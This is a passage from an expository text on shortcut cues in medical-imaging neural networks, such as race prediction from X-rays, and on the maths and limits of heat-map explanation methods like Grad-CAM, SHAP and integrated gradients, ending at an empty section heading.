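The Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, calls such cues shortcuts. Once people identify a shortcut, they can try to train a network to ignore it. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) did this in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* for the direction in which X-rays passed through the patient, and their network did better at outside hospitals.

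Researchers can also screen a collection before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks designed to detect specific shortcuts. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast that revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

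One of those three was BIMCV, a Spanish collection. DeGrave and colleagues had combined COVID-19 images from BIMCV with images of uninfected patients from another collection in the same region, and networks trained on the combination still did poorly elsewhere. So a collection that passes a screening test may contain shortcuts the test doesn't cover, or may acquire new ones when combined with other images.

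### A cue that nobody could find

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The researchers treat race as a social and legal category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe that medical images do not reveal race, but the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from collections they had not trained on, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

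The researchers tested one possible explanation after another:

| Possible cue | AUC for predicting race from it |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |

The networks still scored about 0.95 after the researchers removed the brightness information that reveals bone density, so bone density did not explain their performance either. The networks also worked on images filtered so heavily that people could not make out any anatomy. They usually did almost as well with a ninth of an image as with the whole, and they did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels.

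The network could still be combining ordinary cues. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, thousands of weak clues added up to near certainty, and an X-ray shows far more about a person's build than body-mass index does. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many such features together could account for part of the result.

Later work has narrowed the possibilities. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* studied MRI scans of the heart. Networks still predicted race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but did worse when given only the heart and its immediate surroundings. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) attributes part of the effect to how technicians take and process the images. Such settings are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Gichoya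 and colleagues' networks also worked on images from a single type of machine and a single hospital.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* compared predictions of age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex were accurate and remained accurate at other institutions. This accuracy is surprising but easy to explain, because hearts change with age and differ between the sexes in ways that doctors have measured. Predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. The researchers concluded that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups in their data. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, reach a similar conclusion about chest X-rays.

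In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues predicted patients' sex from photographs of the retina, and Gichoya and colleagues note that networks have also predicted age and smoking status from such photographs. As with race, a successful prediction shows that the image contains information about the trait, but not which features carry it.

A network trained to diagnose disease could use a patient's race without anyone noticing. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a large chest X-ray model that nobody had trained to recognise patients' race, age or sex. Its internal activity still revealed these characteristics more accurately than three experienced radiologists could judge them from the same 480 images.

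MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting characteristics such as race and sex also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups of patients. One would expect this if the models used those characteristics as shortcuts, but the correlation does not prove that they did.

### Which cues held up?

A spurious correlation predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold where people use the model. The X-ray markers are clear examples. Other cues were valid, meaning they kept working on new data, but researchers could explain only some of them.

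| Prediction | Unexpected cue | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | Texture and local shape | Valid and explained | Putting cues in conflict or suppressing them |
| Pneumonia | The hospital | Spurious | Varying the rate of disease at each hospital, then testing at a third |
| COVID-19 | Side markers and the position of the shoulders | Spurious | Altering the cues and testing at other hospitals |
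| Age and sex from heart ultrasound | Probably known differences between hearts | Valid and explained | Testing at other institutions and comparing with known anatomy |
| Sex from retinal photographs | Not identified by the prediction itself | Unexplained when first reported | Successful prediction |
| Race from chest X-rays | Partly how technicians take the images | Valid in several collections, partly explained | Testing on other collections and ruling out single causes |

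Explaining a cue does not always make it more trustworthy. If a network recognises race partly from the settings of the imaging machine, its predictions may fail when a hospital changes those settings.

A cue can also be valid, fully explained and still dangerous. Selbst and Barocas explain why the pneumonia model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma monitored their breathing and went to hospital earlier, where doctors treated them more intensively. The correlation was real, but it depended on that care. If a hospital gave these patients less attention because the model rated them as low-risk, it would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

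Zech and colleagues give a similar example from X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network could learn to look for the tube. This might work in every hospital, but the network would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. A cue should be trusted only if it still works for the people the network is needed to assess.

### Can testing replace an explanation?

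People often judge a strange cue by whether they can think of a reason for it. Selbst and Barocas show that this test is unreliable, using the example of a network that was meant to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. The obvious explanation is that photographers find wolves in snowy places. While writing their article, however, they disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and realised that the opposite finding would have seemed just as sensible.

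External validation means testing a network on data from places that supplied none of its training data. It can expose a shortcut without anyone having to guess the shortcut first, and it helped to do so in both X-ray studies. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss some shortcuts. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If one sex has more COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex to improve its score without detecting any disease.

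A network that looks for chest tubes could likewise pass an ordinary external test. To catch it, researchers would have to test it on patients with a collapsed lung and no tube, which they would think to do only if they already suspected the cue. Success at one new hospital does not guarantee success at the next. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, who co-wrote the study, recommends that hospitals train models on their own data when they have enough. But local data can contain shortcuts too, as Mount Sinai's reversed images show.

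Some philosophers argue that a good track record is still enough to justify trust. Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and argued that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view, called computational reliabilism, which holds that people may believe an algorithm's results if it "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). Scientists trust instruments such as microscopes for much the same reason.

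The comparison with aspirin is weaker than it seems. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others to see what it changes. A test on stored X-rays shows only how often the network's answers match the labels. An equivalent trial would let doctors use the network for some patients and not for others, then compare the patients' outcomes.

A claim that a network is reliable "most of the time" also has to specify which cases it covers. Zech and colleagues' network was reliable on a mixture of patients from two hospitals, with an AUC of 0.931. But a doctor at either hospital never sees that mixture, and the AUC was 0.805 at one hospital and 0.733 at the other.

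Doboszewski and Elder accept that people can trust opaque methods, but only where other methods provide independent checks, as in the imaging of black holes. A few radio telescopes spread around the world collect so little of the signal that many pictures fit the data. Astronomers can compare a neural network's picture with those from other methods, and if the checks are good enough, they have little need to understand the network.

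In medicine, a second network trained on the same X-rays would be a poor check on a strange cue, because it could learn the same shortcut. The labels may not be an independent check either. At Mount Sinai, the software that labelled the images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. A laboratory test or the later course of the illness would be better evidence.

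### Evidence that connects a network to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan is concerned with understanding as well as reliability. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart quotes her claim that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena." She thinks the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to capture. Research can reduce this uncertainty without looking inside the network.

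Strange cues differ in how much independent evidence supports them. Doctors have long known that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, which supports a network that diagnoses cancer from photographs of moles. There was no comparable evidence for predicting race from X-rays, and what people know about pneumonia counts against a connection between the disease and the hospital tokens.

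But knowledge about moles supports the network only if the network uses the moles. Doctors also know a great deal about how pneumonia appears in X-rays, yet Zech and colleagues' network used the hospital where an X-ray was taken as a cue. To reduce link uncertainty, researchers therefore need at least a rough idea of which cue the network relies on, so opacity matters more than Sullivan suggests.

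Beisbart similarly objects that to understand why something is the case, people need an explanation that is at least roughly correct, that they have good reason to accept, and that they can reason with. A network's output could provide this understanding only if the network contained such an explanation, and scientists usually don't know whether it does. Beisbart accepts that they can still use networks to gather information in a wider investigation. In the research on race, for example, the networks' results showed that the images contained some cue, and researchers then looked for it by removing parts of the images and comparing patients.

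Understanding a cue is a higher standard than trusting it. A hospital could reasonably use a cue that nobody understands if it had checked the results well enough, but it could not claim to have learned from the cue how the disease affects the body.

### Records of how people built the network

Selbst and Barocas suggest asking a model's developers to justify their choices. They want developers to record a project's aims and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how people use its outputs to make decisions. Developers could publish the records or keep them for regulators and courts.

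Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data that predict missed payments for no apparent reason. The model rejects Black applicants more often than others, and some of them sue. If the law accepted only cues that make intuitive sense, the lender would lose as soon as its engineer admitted to having no explanation. But the team might have documented tests showing that the racial gap was smaller with the data than without them. That would be a good reason to use the data even though nobody could explain why they worked, but Selbst and Barocas do not think it would automatically decide the case.

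Other legal scholars are more suspicious of unexplained cues. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich argue that if a cue predicts both job performance and membership of a legally protected group, and the employer cannot say why it predicts performance, courts should presume that it stands in for membership of the group. Selbst and Barocas object that an unknown third factor might explain the correlation, so this rule could forbid legitimate discoveries.

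The X-ray findings partly support Grimmelmann and Westreich's suspicion, because a diagnostic network might be using race even if no doctor could see it in the image. But instead of relying on a presumption, a hospital can measure the network's errors separately for each group of patients and test whether those errors change when researchers remove information about race.

Records of people's choices are less useful for a CNN than for the lender's model, because the lender's engineer chose to include social media data and could explain why, while nobody chose to have a network look at metal tokens. The most useful records for a CNN describe where the images came from, which machines produced them and how people labelled them. DeGrave and colleagues call for researchers to report such details routinely. A note that all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the others from a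 different one would have been enough to alert readers to the problem.

Records can include only what people have noticed, however, and nobody on the Mount Sinai research team knew about the reversed images until they looked. Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation. They expect standards to improve as common flaws become known, because failing to check for a known flaw is careless. After Zech and colleagues' study, anyone who trains a network on scans from several hospitals has reason to check whether it can tell the hospitals apart.

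## What do heat maps show about a decision?

A heat map is the usual tool for finding which parts of an image affected a network's answer. For example, it can help check whether a network diagnoses pneumonia from the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. But the methods of making heat maps define a pixel's score differently, so two correctly computed maps of the same decision can conflict.

### Six ways to score a pixel

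The simplest method uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start with a linear model, S(I) = wᵀI + b, in which the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel of image I matters. A CNN is not linear, but very close to a particular image I₀ it behaves almost like a linear model with the weights

w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀,

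where S is the score for one class before the softmax. Backpropagation computes all these weights in a single pass. In a colour image, a pixel's score is the largest absolute value of w among its three channels. The bright pixels are those where the smallest change would alter the class score the most.

Occlusion involves larger changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering part of a photograph and measuring the effect on the classifier's output. The score of patch i is

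F(x) − F(x with patch i covered),

where F is the output. It shows how much the network depends on that patch while the rest of the image stays the same.

LIME covers many patches at once. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, divided each X-ray into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They then ran the network on 1,000 copies of the X-ray with different superpixels blanked out. LIME fits a linear model to the results,

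g(z) = b + Σ wⱼzⱼ,

where zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is blank. Copies that resemble the original usually count for more in the fit. The weight wⱼ is the score of superpixel j, so the map describes a simple imitation of the network, which may or may not be a good one.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, noticed that a gradient can be zero even when an input has had a large effect, because the output may have levelled off. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and gradually turns it into the actual image x. It adds up the gradients along the way:

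IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, and a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it means that each score is a pixel's share of that difference. With a black baseline, any black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores 0, however much the network relies on it. This matters in X-rays, where air looks dark and a dark area can be a sign of disease.

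Shapley values come from game theory and divide up the same difference in another way. The computer switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's score is its average effect over all n! orders in which the n inputs could be switched:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [F(earlier inputs and i switched) − F(earlier inputs switched)].

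The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, so SHAP, the usual software for this, switches pixels on and off in groups and approximates the average. Users must also choose whether to replace an absent pixel with a fixed value, with values from other images, or with values that are likely given the visible pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the last two options agree only if the inputs are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

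Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, whose team included Dhruv Batra, use the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ),

where Z is the number of cells in a feature map. A feature map gets a large weight αₖ if raising its values would raise the class score. The ReLU removes places where the evidence counts against the class. The result shows where the features that support the class were active.

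For VGG, a Grad-CAM map has only 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels when software stretches the map over the photograph. But the sizes of VGG's filters and pooling windows let a cell's value depend on a patch of up to 196 × 196 pixels. The pixels that mattered may therefore lie well outside the bright area.

### One decision, several correct answers

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a tiny network to show how much the choice of method matters. It has two inputs and computes

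f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

Suppose x₁ measures how clearly a cat's ears are visible and x₂ measures how clearly its whiskers are. In a photograph that shows both clearly, x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the output is 1. At the baseline, x₁, x₂ and the output are all 0.

- **Gradient:** The sum of the inputs is 2, well above the point where the output levels off at 1. Changing either input slightly has no effect, so both score 0.
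- **Occlusion:** If the ears are covered, f(0, 1) is still 1. The same is true of the whiskers, so both score 0.
- **Integrated gradients:** On the way from the baseline to the photograph, both inputs equal α and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each scores 0.5.
- **Shapley values:** Whichever input is switched first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores 0.5.

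The weights LIME gives the two inputs depend on its settings. If all four combinations of visible and hidden inputs count equally, the best linear fit gives each input a weight of 0.5. The more heavily LIME counts combinations close to the original photograph, the closer both weights get to 0.

All these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The zeros show that the output doesn't change when the photograph changes slightly or when one feature is covered at a time. The network still uses the ears and whiskers, because covering both would reduce the output to 0. The scores of 0.5 divide the whole difference in output between the photograph and the baseline equally between the two inputs. Covering only the ears would not change the output, even though they score 0.5.

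Comparing this function with two others shows what each method can distinguish. Each number in the table is the score that both inputs receive at (1, 1).

| Function | How the inputs combine | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
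| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for all three functions, although covering the ears would leave the output at 1 in the first case, reduce it to 0 in the second and halve it in the third. The two methods can also disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values divide it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

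The first function resembles a common situation in photographs. CNNs can often classify an image confidently from a small fraction of its pixels, so several parts of the image may each be enough to classify it. Covering any one of them would then barely change the output.

### Does the map depend on the network?

A heat map can explain a network's decision only if it would look different for a network that had learned something else. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of whether heat maps meet this condition. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and made a new map at each stage. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network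 trained on the correct labels.

When the researchers randomised the network's weights, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so these methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

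In an integrated gradients map of a bird, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once. The bird remained visible partly because the formula multiplies each integral by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline the photograph appears in the map whatever the weights are. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness could mistake the outline of the bird for evidence about the network.

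Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data. The edge detector's output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A map that outlines the object in a photograph may therefore look convincing but contain no information about the decision.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task. If each photograph contains one object, a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight that object. The paper therefore uses images containing two objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because their maps for trained networks highlighted the relevant object and differed from the maps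 for random networks.

Passing the test is weak evidence too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps made of random noise easily get high scores, because two sets of noise don't resemble each other. Maps also score higher for changing even when randomising some weights has little effect on the network's output. The test can reveal that a method ignores the weights, but it can't show that a method uses them correctly.

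### Questions that the scores cannot answer

Heat map methods are difficult to test by experiment because a strange map may accurately reflect a network that itself behaves strangely. If researchers delete the highlighted pixels and the output falls, the reason may be only that the network was not trained on images with holes in them. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separated these effects from faults in the method, so they chose their method by axioms, which are properties that any good method should have.

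*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that satisfying two popular axioms, completeness and linearity, does not make an attribution method reliable for some common purposes. Linearity requires that when a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms.

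The theorem is about someone who looks at an input's score and tries to work out how the output would respond if that input changed by up to some amount δ. For example, they may want to know whether brightening part of an image would raise or lower the output, or whether a watermark affects it at all. They have to decide between two possible behaviours. Sensitivity and specificity are their chances of being right when the model behaves in one way or the other, each measured for the least favourable model. Under the theorem's conditions,

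sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

For a model f with one input, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(x′). If f is 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at the actual value x = 1, the score is 1, whether f rose steadily, levelled off halfway, or climbed to 2 and started falling again. Yet raising the input slightly would increase the output in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and reduce it in the third. With more inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each of them.

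The result holds under four conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear.
2. The input can vary continuously around its current value.
3. The baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question.
4. The possible models include ones that behave in either way near the image and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which has no baseline and isn't complete. For a small enough change, the gradient can always distinguish a model that responds clearly to an input from one that hardly responds. The theorem also doesn't show that integrated gradients or Shapley values are wrong. They correctly divide the difference in the model's output between the image and the baseline, but people often use them to answer a different question. Geirhos and colleagues proved a similar limit for feature visualisation.

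Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, which might be easier to explain than the worst case. They trained CNNs on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, then changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient all predicted the networks' responses about as well as guessing. On tabular data such as credit records, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better.

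The image experiments are a harsh test because people usually look for bright regions in a heat map, not for what one pixel does. A method could be wrong about many single pixels and still highlight the right corner of an X-ray. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but it doesn't establish how often the methods fail on regions in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly by running it on many altered images. In one example, a watermark covers 10 pixels and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in them can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. This calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. An ordinary CNN's output can exceed that limit, so it would need more runs.

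### Images with a known answer

To check a heat map, researchers need to know which parts of an image the network uses. In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) tried to make sure they knew this by generating the images themselves. A cellular automaton is a rule that builds a pattern of black and white cells row by row. In the simplest kind, the colour of each cell depends on three cells in the row above. The researchers trained CNNs to distinguish images generated by a particular rule from images with the same pixels in random order.

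They then divided each image into quadrants, left one intact, shuffled the rows in another and the columns in a third, and shuffled all the pixels in the last. The fully shuffled quadrant contained no information about the rule, so a good map should give it the lowest score and the intact quadrant the highest. The networks classified these images with close to 100% accuracy.

With the quadrants in fixed positions, most gradient-based methods passed the test on VGG19, a 19-layer version of VGG. Several assigned the intact quadrant about five times as much importance as the fully shuffled one. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, was the exception, and it did no better than chance when the researchers moved the quadrants at random. Guided backpropagation gave the best results, followed by the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. Occlusion and LIME failed.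 The results also depended on the network, since only two methods passed on fully retrained versions of InceptionV1 and ResNet18.

Guided backpropagation therefore came first in this test, although it had failed the randomisation test. This may be because it tends to reproduce structure in the image, and here the quadrant with the most structure was also the relevant one. Running the method on a network with random weights would help check this.

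Occlusion may have failed for a simpler reason. Lei and colleagues covered only three pixels at a time, and the automaton's pattern repeats throughout the intact quadrant, so the network could easily have found the same evidence elsewhere, as with the ears and whiskers. A larger patch might have given a different result.

The informative parts of an image are also not always the parts that the network uses. Lei and colleagues found that their partly retrained version of VGG19 favoured the top left corner. A heat map that showed this preference would have been faithful to the network but would have received a lower score.

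*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, tests heat maps on a network deliberately given a shortcut, which makes it easier to know what the network relied on. The network was trained with a marker in some of its images. It was right on 98.0% of marked test images but only 63.0% of clean ones, so it clearly relied on the marker. The table shows how often the brightest point of each map fell on the marker's position.

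| Method | Marked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 96% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 100% | 92% |

The textbook treats the result on clean images as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the heat map reveals the network's dependence on that spot even when the marker is absent. This is useful to someone who already knows about the marker, but anyone else would see a bright patch over an empty part of the picture and might conclude that the method was broken.

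### How the methods perform in recent tests

Grad-CAM continues to pass randomisation tests. *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents a small CNN that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs of leaves. Its Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform after the researchers randomised the end of the network.

An insertion test on the same network gave weaker results. The test restores an image's pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the network recovers its answer. Grad-CAM and a variant scored 0.932 and 0.925, compared with 0.902 for restoring pixels in random order. The random order's high score left little room for improvement, but the results are still weak support for the claim that the highlighted region is sufficient for the decision. When the researchers masked the images according to the Grad-CAM maps, the network's confidence fell by an average of 41.5%.

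*NObSP* (2026) notes that no single test of heat maps is neutral between the families of methods that produce them. For example, deleting pixels one at a time is a poor way to test maps that score whole regions.

In a more practical test, Chapagai and colleagues asked whether heat maps can reveal which of a network's decisions are wrong. They trained a CNN on chest X-rays from the NIH and tested it on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Its Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. But on the Stanford X-rays, the map's brightest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for only 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked the same findings.

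To measure how sensible a map looked, they divided the share of its total score that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. They used the AUC to measure how well this ratio separated the network's correct findings from its false alarms.

| Hospital | Concentration of the map on the chest | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
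| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At every hospital, the network's confidence predicted whether its findings were correct better than its heat maps did, though not very well. A checking rule that combined the two, calibrated on NIH images, worked slightly worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. Maps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more common among wrong findings at the NIH, but more common among correct ones in Hanoi.

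The structure of the network helps to explain this. Its last step takes the average of each feature map and adds up the averages with weights wₖ. If b is the bias and each map has N cells, then

score − b = Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aᵏ) = (1/N) × (sum over all cells of Σₖ wₖAᵏ).

Apart from a constant factor, the expression inside the last sum is the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU removes its negative values. This map, with its negative values included, divides the score exactly among the cells, so it is faithful to the last step. But a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence in the chest, and the map shows how that evidence is spread out without showing whether it indicates disease.

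Chapagai and colleagues tested only one property of the maps, and a false alarm could easily involve the wrong part of the chest. Some of the NIH labels are also wrong, so a few of the predictions counted as false alarms there may have been correct. Still, LIME and SHAP did not reliably identify errors across the hospitals either.

The next table summarises the randomisation tests, Lei and colleagues' test on VGG19 with fixed quadrants, and the impossibility theorem. The randomisation result for SHAP comes from *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), which used a fast approximation.

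| Method | Does the map change with random weights? | Does it find the intact quadrant? | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided backpropagation | No with ordinary images, yes with two objects | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | The signs change, but the picture looks similar | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes, for a gradient-based version | Yes |
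| Grad-CAM | Yes, including in 2026 | No result | No |
| Occlusion | No result | No | No |
| LIME | No result | No | No |

### Is a narrower question enough?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a method that fails at one task can still be useful for another. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, and occlusion shows the effect of covering one patch with a particular filler. A developer who wants to know whether a network relies on a marker in the corner of its images can learn a lot from Grad-CAM. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that users should define their task before they choose a method.

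This is a good defence, but it gives heat maps a smaller role than they often have. Once someone has defined the task precisely, they can usually test the network directly. The COVID-19 researchers, for example, swapped side markers between X-rays and measured how the odds changed. A heat map is most useful earlier, when nobody yet knows what to swap. A bright patch over a metal token is a good reason to run the experiment, but the network may be relying on the token even if no patch appears.

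Heat maps therefore address only inscrutability, and only part of it. Grad-CAM reduces VGG's billions of multiplications to 196 numbers that a person can take in at a glance. It adds together hundreds of feature maps at each position, which discards information about what each map detected.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map for "tiger cat" covers the cat but doesn't show why the network chose that label over another kind of cat. To bring out details such as the stripes, they multiplied the map by one from guided backpropagation. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, later failed the randomisation test, so the stripes in its map may have come from the photograph rather than from anything the network used.

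The image of a cat with an elephant's skin poses the same problem. The cat's shape and the elephant's texture are in the same place, so a heat map could highlight the animal whether the network answered "cat" or "elephant".

Even a heat map that identified the cue would not resolve nonintuitiveness, because it would not explain why the cue is correlated with the label. People can supply that reason themselves when a map highlights a metal token, but not when a network recognises a patient's race from an X-ray. A small part of the image was usually enough for the networks that did this, so even an accurate map might highlight nearly everything and show doctors nothing they could recognise.

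## Why can an explanation persuade and still mislead?

A heat map only marks places in an image. To turn it into a reason, a person has to name what lies under the bright patch and assume that the network responded to it. Most people then also think of why that thing would go with the label. Much of the resulting explanation comes from the person looking at the map.

### A correlation planted on purpose

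The best-known example of this kind is a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained this classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, little more than a weighted sum, of features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

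The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

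| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have spotted the snow on a second look, since both mistakes pointed to it and 12 students had already thought of it. The experiment shows that people recognise a familiar cue when an explanation highlights it, but it doesn't show that explanations generally uncover cues.

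Later accounts have made the case sound more impressive. Selbst and Barocas write that the researchers "discovered" the snow in a deep-learning model, and the philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also describes a deep network. Neither mentions that the researchers had created the correlation themselves.

### Where the story comes from

Selbst and Barocas give three reasons why the example is so convincing: people can see and name snow, snow is obviously not part of what makes an animal a wolf, and people can easily explain the mistake, since wolves tend to live in snowy places. They add that this explanation persuades people even though it may not be true.

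Snow went with wolves in this case only because three researchers had chosen the photographs that way. Selbst and Barocas disagreed, from memory, about which animal had stood in the snow, and either version was easy to explain, so a plausible explanation was available even for the wrong one. The evidence also doesn't show that the classifier was detecting snow specifically. It responded to light backgrounds too, so it might have called a husky on pale sand a wolf.

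Rich Caruana and colleagues found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This case seems similar, but its explanation had better support. The explanation is that doctors treated these patients sooner and more intensively, and a hospital can check that against its records instead of accepting it because it sounds right.

Caruana and colleagues concluded that models should be simple enough for experts to compare each relationship with what they know. Selbst and Barocas's imaginary variant, in which the model relies on skin cancer instead of asthma, shows a limit of this advice. An expert could easily read the rule and still not know whether to keep it.

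People then fall back on one of two defaults, neither of which depends on evidence about skin cancer and pneumonia. According to Selbst and Barocas, the technical approach is to remove obviously wrong relationships and keep the rest, which would include the skin-cancer rule. Legal scholars such as Grimmelmann and Westreich would reject a rule that nobody can explain, at least when it disadvantages a protected group.

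Heat maps make it harder for experts to notice that they lack an explanation and need a default assumption. When a model uses a named input such as "skin cancer", an expert who can't explain its role knows that something is missing. A heat map may highlight a patch of lung without naming which feature the model used, so a doctor can assume it was a familiar one.

### What the critics object to

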